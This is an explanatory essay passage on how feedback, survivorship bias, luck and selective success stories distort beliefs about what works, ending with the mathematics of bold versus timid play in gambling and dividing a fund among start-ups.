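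People can underrate an option simply because they try it less after poor early results, even if they don't abandon it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option with a true average of 0 and results that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If her first two results average +1, the later ones dilute them, and she can expect a final average of 0.17. If they average −1, she can expect −0.67. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% end up with an average below the true value.

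Denrell also shows that even perfectly rational learners, who take the size of their sample into account, have this problem. Their beliefs are correct on average, but only because a few who kept trying the option have higher estimates. Most still underestimate it.

One remedy is to react more slowly, though Denrell and March note that slow learners also persist longer with options that really are bad. Another is to fix the number of tries in advance. Pressing the 1,000-point button 230 times gives a 90% chance of seeing the prize at least once. If the button never gives the prize, the learner loses 690 points she would have earned from the safe button. If she has 1,000 presses in total, the trial is worthwhile when the chance that the button is good is above about 10%. It also helps to see what the other button would have given, because she then gets the evidence without the risk.

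### Why what already pays crowds out the rest

The same thing happens to organisations, even without an unlucky start. March points out that the result of an activity depends both on its potential and on how good the organisation already is at it. Each success at a familiar activity encourages more of it, which brings more practice and so more success.

Suppose a workshop has an old method that could earn 10 a month if its staff mastered it, and they are 80% of the way there. A new method could earn 20, but they are only 20% of the way there. Each month of practice with a method adds five percentage points. The old method earns 8 in the first month and the new one earns 4. If the staff switch, they earn less than the old method would have earned in each of the first six months, and their total after a year is still slightly lower, at 114 against 115. After two years it is higher, at 344 against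 235. A manager who chose the method that earned more each month would stay with the old one and never learn that switching would have earned more.

That example leaves out the uncertainty. The manager knows what the old method earns but only hopes the new one will earn 20, and most new ideas turn out worse than the old ones, so sticking with the old method is often right. Basic research may also produce its returns years later in another division or company, so the person deciding whether to fund it sees mostly the cost.

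March used a computer simulation to study how organisations might resist this drift. It has 50 people and 30 statements about the world, each either true or false. The organisation has an official view on each statement, and March calls these views its code. Everyone starts with random beliefs and gradually adopts those in the code, while the code shifts towards the majority opinion of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code.

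In a simulated organisation, the official view ended up more accurate, averaged over 80 runs, when people adopted it slowly. Quick learners stop disagreeing with it before the organisation can learn anything from them. A mixture of quick and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the new knowledge but the quick ones gained most from it, so individuals have little reason to learn slowly.

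Replacing staff can help for the same reason. Newcomers know less than the people they replace, but sometimes one of them is right where the official view is wrong. Turnover matters most when the world changes. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in every period and nobody left, the official view became more accurate for a while, then declined until it was no better than a coin toss. Replacing a tenth of the people in each period prevented the decline.

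The simulation assumes that the organisation can tell whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, but an organisation stuck in its habits often cannot.

March also shows that feedback can improve an organisation while making it less likely to come first. Practice usually makes results better on average and more predictable. If the results of 101 firms follow the same bell curve, each firm has about a 1% chance of coming first. If one firm then raises its average by half a standard deviation and halves its spread, its chance falls to about 0.06%, because it now almost never has an extraordinary year. With only one competitor, a higher average would always improve its chance of coming first.

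### Too few hands to tell

Even unbiased feedback on the right goal can mislead when luck has a large effect on results. The 2026 essay *Playing in the dark* compares the effort to make powerful AI go well with poker. According to the essay, a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck matters more than skill below roughly 100,000 hands. Humanity will go through the arrival of powerful AI only once, which is equivalent to playing a single hand.

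Poker results are more informative than that figure suggests. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, analysed 456 million records of online poker, each covering one player in one hand, and concluded that skill outweighs chance after about 1,500 hands. But their sample includes many weak players, and it is much easier to tell a weak player from a good one than to tell two good players apart. Suppose one good player wins 5 big blinds (a standard bet) more per hundred hands than another, and luck gives each player's results a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per hundred hands. The better player will be ahead 55% of the time after 1,500 hands and 87% of the time after 100,000.

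The records also show how much early success can mislead. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in six months. The gap between the top and bottom tenths was 72 big blinds per hundred hands. In the next six months it was under 20, roughly a quarter of the original gap.

An investor makes far fewer bets than a card player. To have the usual 80% chance of showing that she picks winners 15% of the time, when the average is 10%, she would need about 315 investments. At ten a year, that would take more than thirty years.

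When people can't see the real result, they manage whatever they can count. The essay gives the example of the Vietnam War, when Robert McNamara's analysts tracked casualties, flights and kill ratios, and these figures improved while the United States lost. The essay argues that tests of AI systems could mislead people in the same way, and that nobody can tell from current results when to change course or what to change to. It therefore recommends a diversified portfolio, including ideas that most people in the field think unpromising, and compares this to a venture fund that commits its money for ten years.

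A portfolio is a sensible response to ignorance if only some of the bets have to work. If the signals are really uninformative, ideas that the consensus dislikes are as good as any others and probably get too little money. But if the consensus is even slightly informative, many neglected ideas are neglected for good reason. The comparison with venture capital also supports the essay less than it seems to. A fund's investors commit for a decade, but its partners decide round by round which companies get more money. A long commitment to the whole portfolio is compatible with quick decisions about any part whose results can be checked.

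### What a usable signal needs

A reward signal should be quick, cheap and related to the final goal, but few signals are all three. The best tradeoff depends on the kind of search.

If the results of attempts follow a bell curve and a signal has a correlation of ρ with the final result, choosing the attempt with the best signal gives, on average, ρ times the gain from choosing with perfect knowledge. The venture partners whose scores had a correlation of 0.1 with returns would gain only 0.25 standard deviations by picking their favourite of 100 companies. With a correlation of 0.5, they would gain 0.77 by picking from only ten.

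Speed matters more when each attempt builds on the last. Suppose a company has two years and can use either a monthly signal with a correlation of 0.3 or a yearly one with a correlation of 0.9. If it picks the best of the versions it has tested, the two signals are about equally good, with gains of 0.58 and 0.51. If instead it tries one change at a time and keeps every change that looks good, and the gains add up, the monthly signal produces four times the gain. But if the correlation is negative, as it is for a robot in a dead end, a faster signal takes the company further in the wrong direction.

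The relation can be checked against past attempts whose final results are known, as Bing's engineers did when they compared their raters' opinions with what users did later. But the relation may not hold once people start aiming at the signal, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Review Essay* gives the example, perhaps apocryphal, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras to reduce their number, which led people to start breeding cobras. A start-up that pays its sales staff for each new sign-up may likewise collect thousands of users who never come back.

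## Why do failures go unseen, and what does that do to beliefs about success?

Bing's engineers could check their raters' opinions because they had kept the results of ideas that failed. Most people who try to learn from success have no such record. They can see the companies that still exist and the projects that worked, but they know little about the rest.

### Vanished ventures and hidden attempts

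Failures go unseen in two ways. Some ventures fail and close, and hardly anyone writes about them, which makes success look more common than it is. Others succeed after a string of failed attempts, but people remember only the attempt that worked, so the success looks like a single bold move instead of the result of a long search.

The mobile game Angry Birds came out in December 2009 and had a billion downloads by May 2012. The Next Web's *Inside the nest* (2012), which draws on interviews with managers at Rovio, the game's Finnish developer, reports that the studio had made more than 50 games since 2003 without a runaway hit. Apple's *Angry Birds* puts the number at 51. Rovio had cut its staff from 50 to 12 and was close to bankruptcy.

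Rovio was a competent studio before it had a hit, though, and not all of its earlier games were failures. Game Developer says that Rovio sold the most successful ones to larger companies such as Namco and EA, and *Ten years at the top* says that Pocket Gamer gave awards to two of the studio's titles. Rovio also earned much of its income by making games to order.

It is hard to say how much the earlier games contributed to Angry Birds. In PocketGamer.biz's *Mistakes, epiphanies, and hard work*, Rovio co-founder Niklas Hed says those games taught the team to fit a lot of content into a small package, but touch screens needed different designs, and a trial version exposed many mistakes. The clearest case of search came after the launch. The game sold about 700 copies a day at first, and in some countries it rose in the charts and then quickly fell. When Rovio added free levels, it quickly rose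 again, so the team repeated this elsewhere. Six months after its release, the game reached the top of the American charts.

The market had also changed. Before Apple opened its App Store, one or two people at each phone company decided which games customers saw, and a studio had to adapt every game to hundreds of handsets. Some of the 51 games might have done much better if they had come out in 2009. Rovio also hadn't learned to make hits reliably. Its 2012 puzzle game Amazing Alex did far less well, even though Rovio could by then advertise it to an enormous audience.

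Someone who thinks Angry Birds was Rovio's first game will overestimate how easily a good studio produces a hit. Rovio's one hit in 52 games suggests a chance of about 2% per game. At that rate, a studio that makes 52 games has a 35% chance of never having a hit. Some studios with the same skill and patience as Rovio have therefore probably made about fifty games without a hit and closed. Counting Rovio's lesser-known games corrects only part of this overestimate, because it leaves out the studios that closed.

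Graham (2017) similarly argues that biographies of famous scientists tend to leave out their mistakes, so readers underestimate the risks they took. Isaac Newton worked on physics, alchemy and theology. Graham thinks the three seemed about equally promising at the time, so Newton made three risky bets and one of them worked. Biographers understandably concentrate on the physics, which we now see as the obvious choice, and we see the rest as eccentricity.

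Newton also hid the evidence himself. King mentions in *The best books on Isaac Newton* that Newton secretly wrote a million words on alchemy. According to The New Atlantis' *The Unknown Newton* (2015), even scholars had trouble getting access to his private papers until the second half of the twentieth century.

Graham gives no evidence that the three subjects looked equally promising, and Newton may not have seen theology as a bet at all. A believer might study Scripture whether or not it was likely to lead to a discovery. Graham's example also leaves out any contemporary of Newton's who made the same three bets and lost them all, because such a person has no biography. Newton's record of one success in three therefore doesn't show how often such bets paid off.

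### Why boldness looks good among survivors

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argues that because failed firms drop out of view, risky practices can seem to improve performance among the survivors even if they don't improve it for firms in general.

Suppose 1,000 cautious firms each earn 5% in a year. Of 1,000 bold firms, 200 earn 40%, and the other 800 lose 15% and close.

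| | Cautious firms | Bold firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average return, all firms | 5% | −4% |
| Firms still open | 1,000 | 200 |
| Average return, firms still open | 5% | 40% |
| Firms among the 200 most profitable | 0 | 200 |

Boldness is a bad policy here, but a researcher who studied the 200 most profitable firms would find that all of them were bold. A more careful researcher might compare them with the other firms still open. She would find that those firms were all cautious, which would make boldness look even better.

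The table combines two kinds of selection. The closures remove the losers, and the researcher then looks only at the top. If the 800 losing firms stayed open, bold firms would have a lower average return than cautious ones, but the top 200 would still all be bold. The average can mislead even if some losers survive. If more than 450 of the 800 close, the average bold firm still open does better than the average cautious one.

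Survivors would make boldness look better than it is even if it were not a bad policy. If the 800 firms lost 3.75% instead of 15%, bold and cautious firms would have the same average return, and the survivors would look exactly as they do in the table. Denrell argues that the same bias makes concentrating resources look better than diversifying, and unreliable, uninformed practices look better than reliable, informed ones. A firm that put everything into one plan is either prominent or gone, while a diversified firm is more likely to have survived with an ordinary record. Surviving companies therefore seem to support Thiel's advice to look for the one best thing and do it, whether or not the advice is good.

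Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, because a bad idea costs far more when its founder persists and keeps persuading others to invest.

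Failures can also go unseen when the firm survives. A firm that drops an unsuccessful strategy is no longer an example of it. Companies promote managers whose risks succeeded and get rid of those whose risks failed, so a junior manager who copies her superiors may also be copying the habits of managers who were forced out years ago.

When failed firms are no longer counted, the survivors can seem to have learned from their mistakes even if they haven't. Firms tend to become more likely to fail in their early years and then less likely as they age. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that chance can produce this pattern without any learning. Suppose each firm starts with two units of cash, and each year it gains one with probability 25%, loses one with probability 25%, and otherwise breaks even. It closes when the cash runs out. No firm can close in the first year.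 In the third year 6.7% of the remaining firms close, but in the twentieth only 2.2% do. The rate falls because the firms that were lucky early have built up savings, while the others have closed and no longer lower the average savings.

Low failure rates among old firms and good records among experienced founders fit both independent attempts and search guided by feedback, so neither is evidence for one over the other.

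### Books about excellent companies

Two of the best-selling business books of the last half-century chose companies for their results and looked for what they had in common. *In Search of Excellence* (1982), by Tom Peters and Robert Waterman, found eight shared properties, including a "bias for action". Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001) found seven among 11 companies, including a "culture of discipline".

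Denrell gives his students a deliberately silly example of studying only successes. All successful executives brush their teeth, so a study of them will find that habit in every one. He thinks the common advice to focus on a single core business has the same weakness. Writers can list many successful companies that did so, but he points out that companies focused on one product, such as Kodak and Xerox, are sometimes very poor performers too. When he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also looked at failures, they said no, because they were interested in success.

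An author can also choose the feature to fit the examples. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary population with 17 successes, 6 of which have some feature. An author who picks five successes, four of them with the feature, can make the feature look like the key to success, even though most successes lack it and it is more common among failures. One of the paper's real examples is Malcolm Gladwell's suggestion, in *David and Goliath* (2013), that dyslexia can help people in business. The evidence that successful entrepreneurs are unusually likely to be dyslexic came from a single survey with a 7% response rate.

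Collins was more careful. He screened more than 1,400 large companies and compared the 11 he chose with similar companies that had not made the same leap. This comparison can rule out traits that both groups shared. But his team already knew which companies had succeeded when it studied their leadership and culture, and it relied partly on interviews and old press articles.

The management scholar Phil Rosenzweig thinks this is the bigger problem. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), he argues that people who know a company is doing well will say it has a clear strategy, an inspiring leader and a healthy culture. His main example is the network equipment maker Cisco. When its shares were soaring in 2000, journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill at buying other companies. A year later the shares had collapsed, and journalists criticised it on both counts. He also cites an experiment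 by Barry Staw, who had small groups forecast a company's results and then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered better communication and more team spirit.

The halo effect is harder to correct than the absence of failed firms from the data. Even a researcher who tracks down every failed company will find descriptions that people wrote or remembered after the failure. Denrell told Krakovsky that observers call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the two decisions were much the same. If people credit a company with a "culture of discipline" partly because it succeeded, finding that culture in successful companies proves very little about why they succeeded.

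The later record of the praised companies is mixed. A November 1984 *Business Week* cover story, "Oops!", reported that at least 14 of the 43 companies in *In Search of Excellence* had run into trouble. Collins's 11 included the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which the American government took control of in September 2008, and the electronics chain Circuit City, which filed for bankruptcy two months later. Others, such as the steelmaker Nucor, continued to do well.

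These collapses show less than critics sometimes suggest. Any group chosen for extraordinary results will probably do less well afterwards, even if the eight properties or the seven did help, because those results were partly luck. The later record does count against the stronger claim that companies with these properties can expect to stay great. It also suggests that a reader would have learned more from a list of companies chosen by their culture in 1960, before anyone knew the results.

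### Why the very best may not be the most skilled

It is usually reasonable to assume that people with better results are more skilled on average, even if luck played a part. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that this can fail at the very top. Luck matters more in settings where an early success brings attention that leads to further success, and extreme results come mostly from those settings. In a summary of his research, Denrell writes that an extreme performance is better evidence of how strongly earlier success led to later success than of exceptional skill.

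Suppose that 1,000 singers, 100 of them brilliant, each release a song. Half the songs sell on merit and can reach the middle of the chart but not the top. In this group, half of the brilliant singers and 2% of the others reach the middle. The other half of the songs can spread widely from person to person if they have a lucky start. In this group, 8% of the brilliant singers and 4% of the others reach the top, and the remaining songs disappear.

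| | Brilliant singers | Other singers | Share who are brilliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the chart | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| Middle of the chart | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| All who released a song | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Singers at the top of the chart are better than average, but much worse than those in the middle. If a record label signed everyone in the chart, 52% of its singers would be brilliant, compared with 18% if it signed only those at the top. Similarly, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show that the average skill of people who survive a selection can rise at first and then fall.

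Real charts provide some evidence of this. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard Hot 100 from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45, while acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted next single. In Warwick Business School's *WBS academics win best paper prize at Strategic Management Society conference*, Liu says that he and Denrell found the same reversal in 6.8 million performance records from various fields, where exceptional successes later did worse than the second best.

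The Billboard data show that copying the acts at the top, or paying the most for them, is a poor way to get the next hit. Acts in the top 20 aren't necessarily less talented, because a singer's next chart position measures popularity rather than talent.

The result depends on luck being much stronger for some people than for others. If it is equally strong for everyone, the pattern changes. Liu and Tsay study this case with academic papers, which gain citations partly because other people have already cited them. In their simulation, ten papers of different quality compete for 1,000 authors, who each choose one to cite. The chance that an author in period t picks paper i is

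P(i,t) = e^u(i,t) / Σ_j e^u(j,t), where u(i,t) = a·q(i) + b·m(i,t−1).

Here q is the paper's quality, between 0 and 1, m is its share of the choices so far, and a and b are their weights. With a at 1, an author is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the best possible paper as the worst possible one with the same share. With b at 4, an author is about 7.4 times as likely to choose a paper with half of all the choices so far as an equally good paper with none.

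When b is 4, a higher share of citations usually means higher quality, except in the middle, where the relation reverses. Mediocre papers with lucky starts end up there, ahead of better papers with unlucky starts. But a mediocre paper can't reach the top, because quality still affects citations, so the most cited papers are the best on average.

Liu and Tsay built this model after asking academics to vote on pairs of well-known papers. In management, papers with 250 to 400 citations got fewer votes than the general trend suggests, while in psychology the relation between citations and votes was nearly flat in the middle. Each survey covered only 64 papers, and Liu and Tsay concede that the choice of papers or voters might explain the dip, so the model is best treated as a possible explanation. Citations and votes were positively correlated overall in both fields, at 0.44 and 0.37, so citations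 were still some guide to what academics admired.

If a few people benefit from runaway luck and most don't, the second best are the ones to learn from. If everyone is subject to the same strong feedback, the very best are good models and the moderately successful are doubtful ones. An outsider rarely knows which case applies.

Skilled people may not be able to explain their success. *Tips From the Top* reports a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after getting advice from earlier players. It found that advice from the best players was no more useful than advice from the others. Players who got the best players' advice thought it had helped them more, apparently because there was more of it.

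Studying only the most successful people can also hide a real cause of success. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (2019) describes this problem in research on experts. If ability and results have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, and both follow a bell curve, the correlation is only about 0.21 among the 5% with the best results. Everyone in that group has done very well, so their results differ too little for ability to explain much. Someone who studied only champions might therefore wrongly conclude that talent hardly matters.

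### Five chosen examples

Readers may already know that success stories leave out the failures, and trust the stories less as a result. Lifchits and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment. They asked 1,650 people recruited online to bet on which of two new start-up founders, a college graduate or a college dropout, was more likely to build a company worth over a billion dollars.

Before betting, some participants saw five billion-dollar companies, shown only with founders who had graduated. Others saw the same five companies, shown only with founders who had dropped out. Each company had at least one founder of each kind. Spotify, for example, was founded by Martin Lorentzon, a graduate, and Daniel Ek, who dropped out. A third group saw no examples.

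The researchers told participants that there were plenty of successful founders of the other kind, then asked questions to check that they understood the examples were one-sided. Participants also had to acknowledge that the founders in the bet came from a representative database that did not include the examples. The main analysis left out anyone who got any of this wrong, which left 1,317 participants, or 80% of the original sample.

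| Examples shown | Participants | Bet on the graduate | At least fairly confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% |

Five true examples therefore moved bets by 55 percentage points, even though participants had just confirmed that someone had picked the examples to fit a story. The graduate examples moved bets by 40 points compared with the group that saw no examples, and the dropout examples moved them by 15.

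The researchers hadn't suggested any reason why education should matter, but 49% of participants who saw graduates and 32% of those who saw dropouts gave a causal explanation, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative. Among participants who saw no examples, 66% gave one. The examples seem to have affected which explanation people gave more than whether they gave one.

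Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. First, participants had to choose one founder or the other, so a slight nudge could sway someone with no real opinion. Most said they were at least fairly confident, which partly answers this concern, but they risked nothing by saying so. Second, the bet gave them little incentive to think hard. The bonus was $1, and the researchers gave each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, so a bet was worth a fifth of a cent on average. People deciding whether to leave college themselves would presumably think harder.

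In other respects the experiment probably understates the effect. A book has a few hundred pages to make its examples vivid and offer reasons for them, and its readers rarely have to confirm that the author picked the cases. Fewer than 4% of participants in any group said they bet as they did because they thought that answer was expected. The experiment is strong evidence that a warning alone does not protect people from one-sided examples, but weaker evidence about how much the examples would change an expensive decision.

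### What successes alone can show

Success stories may still be useful to readers who treat them as fables, as a way to think about leadership without believing that seven properties made 11 companies great. Liu and Tsay add that imitating the most successful is an old human habit that often works, because the most successful are usually better as well as luckier. People who copy role models imperfectly also try new things, which may benefit everyone else.

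The person doing such copying bears the risk, but some of the benefits go to the community. An article by Cambridge Judge Business School (2016) quotes a paper by Liu and Mark de Rond, who argue that teaching managers how to go from good to great will probably disappoint them and may even encourage excessive risks or fraud, since exceptional results are unlikely without either.

Successes can also be real evidence under two conditions, which Lifchits and colleagues derive from Bayes' theorem. Dropouts are more likely than graduates to succeed exactly when dropouts are more common among successful founders than among all founders. In symbols,

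P(success | dropout) > P(success | graduate) if and only if P(dropout | success) > P(dropout).

A reader can apply this test without studying failed companies. But the successes have to be representative, which five chosen examples are not, and the reader has to know how common dropouts are among founders in general. Toothbrushing fails the test because it is about as common among everyone else as among executives.

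Whether dropouts seem more or less likely to succeed than graduates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all founders who dropped out. Suppose that 45% of the founders in a fair sample of successful companies had dropped out. Lifchits and colleagues describe a quick online search which suggested that 57% of American students had not finished college after six years, but that only 33% had dropped out entirely. With a base rate of 33%, dropouts would be 1.7 times as likely to succeed as graduates. With 57%, they would be only 0.6 times as likely. Harvard's dropout rate was 2%, and if founders were like Harvard students, dropouts would be 40 times as likely to succeed. None of these figures is the dropout rate among all founders, which few readers could guess.

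### Putting the failures back

The obvious remedy is to collect failures as well, but when success is rare, a random sample may contain no successes. If 20 out of 10,000 start-ups become huge, a random sample of 220 will include none of them about 64% of the time.

In *case–control sampling*, researchers take all the successes and only a small random sample of the failures, then correct for having left out most of the failures. Lifchits and colleagues cite work by Gary King and Langche Zeng showing that this gives accurate answers and needs less data than ordinary random sampling. Suppose 12 of the 20 huge successes had a founder who could write software. A researcher draws 200 of the 9,980 failures at random and finds that 80 had such a founder.

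| | Founder writes software | Founder doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Successes (all 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Failures in the sample of 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Failures in the whole population, estimated | 3,992 | 5,988 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.30% | 0.13% |

The researcher studies 220 companies instead of 10,000. Each sampled failure stands for 49.9 failures in the population, so she multiplies the number of sampled failures by 49.9 before calculating the chance of a huge success. Without this correction, her estimates would be 13% and 6%, more than forty times the true chances.

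Even so, the estimate is imprecise. Founders who write software seem to be 2.25 times as likely to succeed, but the data are consistent with anything from slightly less likely to nearly six times as likely. Studying all 9,980 failures would narrow the margin of error by only about 5%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having just 20 successes. Comparing 11 great companies with any number of ordinary ones has the same problem.

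The failures also have to come from a list of every company that started. If the researcher uses a directory of companies still trading, she again has only the 1,000 cautious firms and the 200 bold survivors. The information about founders must also date from before the outcome, or the halo effect will return. It is easy to check in old records whether a founder could write software, but hard to check whether the founder was a disciplined leader.

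An even better method is to follow a whole cohort, meaning everyone who started at a certain time, and record what they do before anyone knows how they will end up. In the example of the bold firms, this would show the average return of −4% straight away. Kerr and colleagues came close to doing this when they compared companies with and without venture capital, because they included those that had closed. Economists have also followed the earnings of whole groups of founders.

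Cohort studies can still lose track of people. Yin and colleagues, for example, counted scientists as unsuccessful because they had stopped applying to the NIH. A database of companies also omits the products that each company tried and dropped, so a cohort study of game studios would count Rovio as one success.

The remedy for hidden attempts is to record each one before its result is known. Medical researchers do this by registering trials in public databases, so others can count the trials whose results were never published. A studio that logs every prototype can work out its hit rate and check whether its later prototypes are better than its early ones.

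Lifchits and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people judged better after someone prompted them to think about the evidence they had not seen. Participants in their own experiment did less than this, since they only confirmed that the examples were one-sided. Someone who reads about a founder who mortgaged her house to save her company could ask how many other founders did the same that year, and how many of them lost their houses.

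## When is one large gamble better than many small ones?

Boldness can be the best policy, even though hidden failures make it look better than it is. The clearest cases involve a *threshold goal*, where any result below a fixed level is worth nothing. In their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage imagine someone in a casino with $1,000 who needs $10,000 by morning. Any smaller sum is worthless to her, so she cares only about her chance of reaching the target.

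### Bold and timid play

Suppose she bets on red at an American roulette table, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red and a win pays as much as the stake. *Bold play* means staking everything she has, or only what she needs to reach the target if that is less. She would bet $1,000, then $2,000, then $4,000. After three wins she would have $8,000 and bet only $2,000, so a loss would still leave her with $6,000. Bold play gives her an 8.2% chance of reaching $10,000, compared with about 1 in 20,000 if she bets $100 each time. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against the player, no other way of choosing the stakes beats bold play.

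A player who has 20 units and needs 40 shows the effect of the stakes more clearly. Let p be the chance of winning a bet and q the chance of losing it. If she always bets one unit, which is *timid play*, her chance of getting from x units to a units is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1),

as Siegrist shows in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book. The same formula covers larger fixed stakes if we count in multiples of the stake, so bets of 5 turn 20 and 40 into 4 and 8. (When p is exactly ½, her chance is x/a, whatever the stake.)

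| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching 40, p = 18/38 | Chance of reaching 40, p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47.4% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 44.8% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 10.8% | 98.2% |

Repeating a bet makes the result depend more on the bet's average gain or loss. A player who starts with 20 units and ends with either 40 or nothing has an average final sum of 40 times her chance of success. At roulette she loses an average of 2/38, or 5.3%, of every unit she stakes. A single bet of 20 units therefore costs her 1.05 units on average and leaves 18.95, so her chance of success is 18.95/40, or 47.4%. One-unit bets last for about 298 spins on average, cost her 15.66 units and leave 4.34, so her chance is 10.8%. She does best by staking as little as possible in total, which large bets allow because she finishes sooner. If she instead wins 55% of the time, she gains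 an average of 10% of every unit she stakes, so small bets are better because she stakes more in total before she finishes.

The general proof checks that no single departure from bold play helps. Let F(x) be the bold player's chance of success when she has a fraction x of the target. Then F(x) = pF(2x) when x is at most ½, and F(x) = p + qF(2x − 1) when x is at least ½. Bold play is the best strategy if

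pF(x + y) + qF(x − y) ≤ F(x)

for every fortune x and every stake y she might choose. The left side is her chance if she bets y once and then returns to bold play. If no single change of this kind helps, a series of them can't help either. Siegrist proves the inequality for halves, then quarters, then eighths and so on, and the rest follows because F is continuous.

Other strategies can be as good as bold play. A player with 25 units who needs 40 could bet 15, as bold play requires. She could also bet 5, and then 10 if she wins. If she loses either of these smaller bets, she has 20 left and stakes all of it. Both plans succeed 59.2% of the time at roulette.

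The gambler with $1,000 can do better at the same table by betting on a single number, which wins once in 38 spins on average and pays 35 times the stake. If she stakes about $257, a win takes her to $10,000, and after a loss she can stake slightly more on the next spin. This strategy succeeds about 9.4% of the time, although it looks more reckless than betting on red. It does better because she stakes only about $1,050 in total on average, compared with about $3,400 when she plays boldly on red.

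Small bets are slow, even when the odds are good. Suppose the gambler wins 55% of the time and bets $50 at a time. She has a 98% chance of reaching $10,000, but it takes her 1,764 bets on average, or about 44 hours at 40 spins an hour. If she needs the money by morning, she has to bet more. Without a deadline or a minimum bet, she can make success as close to certain as she likes, so the remaining problem is speed. Leo Breiman conjectured that the fastest method is to make Kelly bets, which stake the share of wealth that gives the highest long-run growth rate, until a single bet to reach the target becomes worthwhile. Hayes (2011), in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, found a favourable game in which another strategy takes at most 13/14 as long as any strategy of this kind.

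The case for bold play also depends on smaller sums being worthless. Playing boldly on red leaves the gambler with about $819 on average, so if her creditor would accept part of the money and wait for the rest, she might do better to keep her $1,000.

### Table limits and growing debts

When a casino limits the size of bets, staking the maximum is not always best. Suppose a player has 49 units, needs 100 and can bet at most 30. If she bets 30 and loses, she has 19, and three wins take her to 38, 68 and 98, just short of her goal. If she bets 29 and loses, she has 20, and three wins take her to 40, 70 and 100. When her chance of winning each bet is low enough, betting 29 is better.

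Schweinsberg (2005), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains that bold play is still the best strategy if the target is an exact multiple of the betting limit, such as three or four times it. He proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, a gambler with some particular fortune can always do better by betting slightly less, however close to even the odds are. For most other limits, whether bold play is best is an open question. He also cites Dubins's result that bold play can fail when the chance of winning depends on how much the player has. This dependence probably matters more for companies than for gamblers, because a company with more money can often hire better people.

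Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, consider a gambler who has $20,000 and owes a loan shark $100,000, a debt that grows by a fixed percentage every time he bets. This ought to favour bold play, since each extra bet adds to his debt, and at even money bold play is still the best strategy. They prove that it is also best for bets that pay less than the stake, provided his chance of winning each bet is at most half. But an earlier paper by Chen, Shepp and Zame found that if a win pays r times the stake and r is above 1, bold play is not optimal when the debt grows by a fraction between 1/r and r per bet. For a single number at roulette, where r is 35, growth of 3% per bet is enough to make bold play suboptimal.

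### Dividing a fund between start-ups

The gambler sees the result of one bet before she makes the next, but an investor often has to divide her money first and wait years for the results. In *Optimizing stakes in simultaneous bets*, Fokkink, Meester and Pelekis (2023) study an investor who divides a fixed sum among any number of independent start-ups. Each start-up has the same probability of success and, if it succeeds, returns the same multiple of the money put into it. The investor wants the best chance of reaching a set total.

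Suppose she has $10 million, and each start-up has a 10% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. Her average return is $10 million however she divides the money. If she divides it equally, her chances are as follows.

| Number of start-ups | At least $10 million | At least $30 million | At least $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
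| 3 | 27.1% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 7.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 54.9% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

With a target of $30 million, three equal stakes are better than one because a single success among the three returns $33 million, and any return above the target doesn't count. With four stakes, one success returns only $25 million, so she needs two. For simultaneous bets, bold play therefore means making as many equal stakes as she can while still needing only one success. If her target were below her $10 million average return, she should spread the money as widely as possible, because her chance of reaching it would approach 100% as the number of start-ups grew.

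In 2015 Endre Csóka conjectured that the best division is always an equal split among some number of start-ups. Fokkink and colleagues prove the conjecture for some values of p, the chance that a start-up succeeds, and t, the target as a fraction of what the investor would get if every start-up succeeded.

- If p is at most ½ and t is above ½, she should put everything into one start-up. This covers the $60 million target, where t is 0.6.
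- If p is below 1/(2k + 1) and t is above 1/(k + 1), for some whole number k, she should follow bold play. This covers the $30 million target, where k is 3, so no division, equal or unequal, beats 27.1%.

They also show where bold play fails. If p is 0.6 and t is 0.65, an investor who backs one start-up succeeds 60% of the time, while an investor with equal stakes in three needs two successes and gets them 64.8% of the time. The conjecture would still hold here, because the three stakes are equal.

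Csóka's conjecture still seems to be open in general, including for many cases where p and t are both below ½. For example, ten equal stakes are probably the best division for the $10 million target, but the proof assumes the conjecture.

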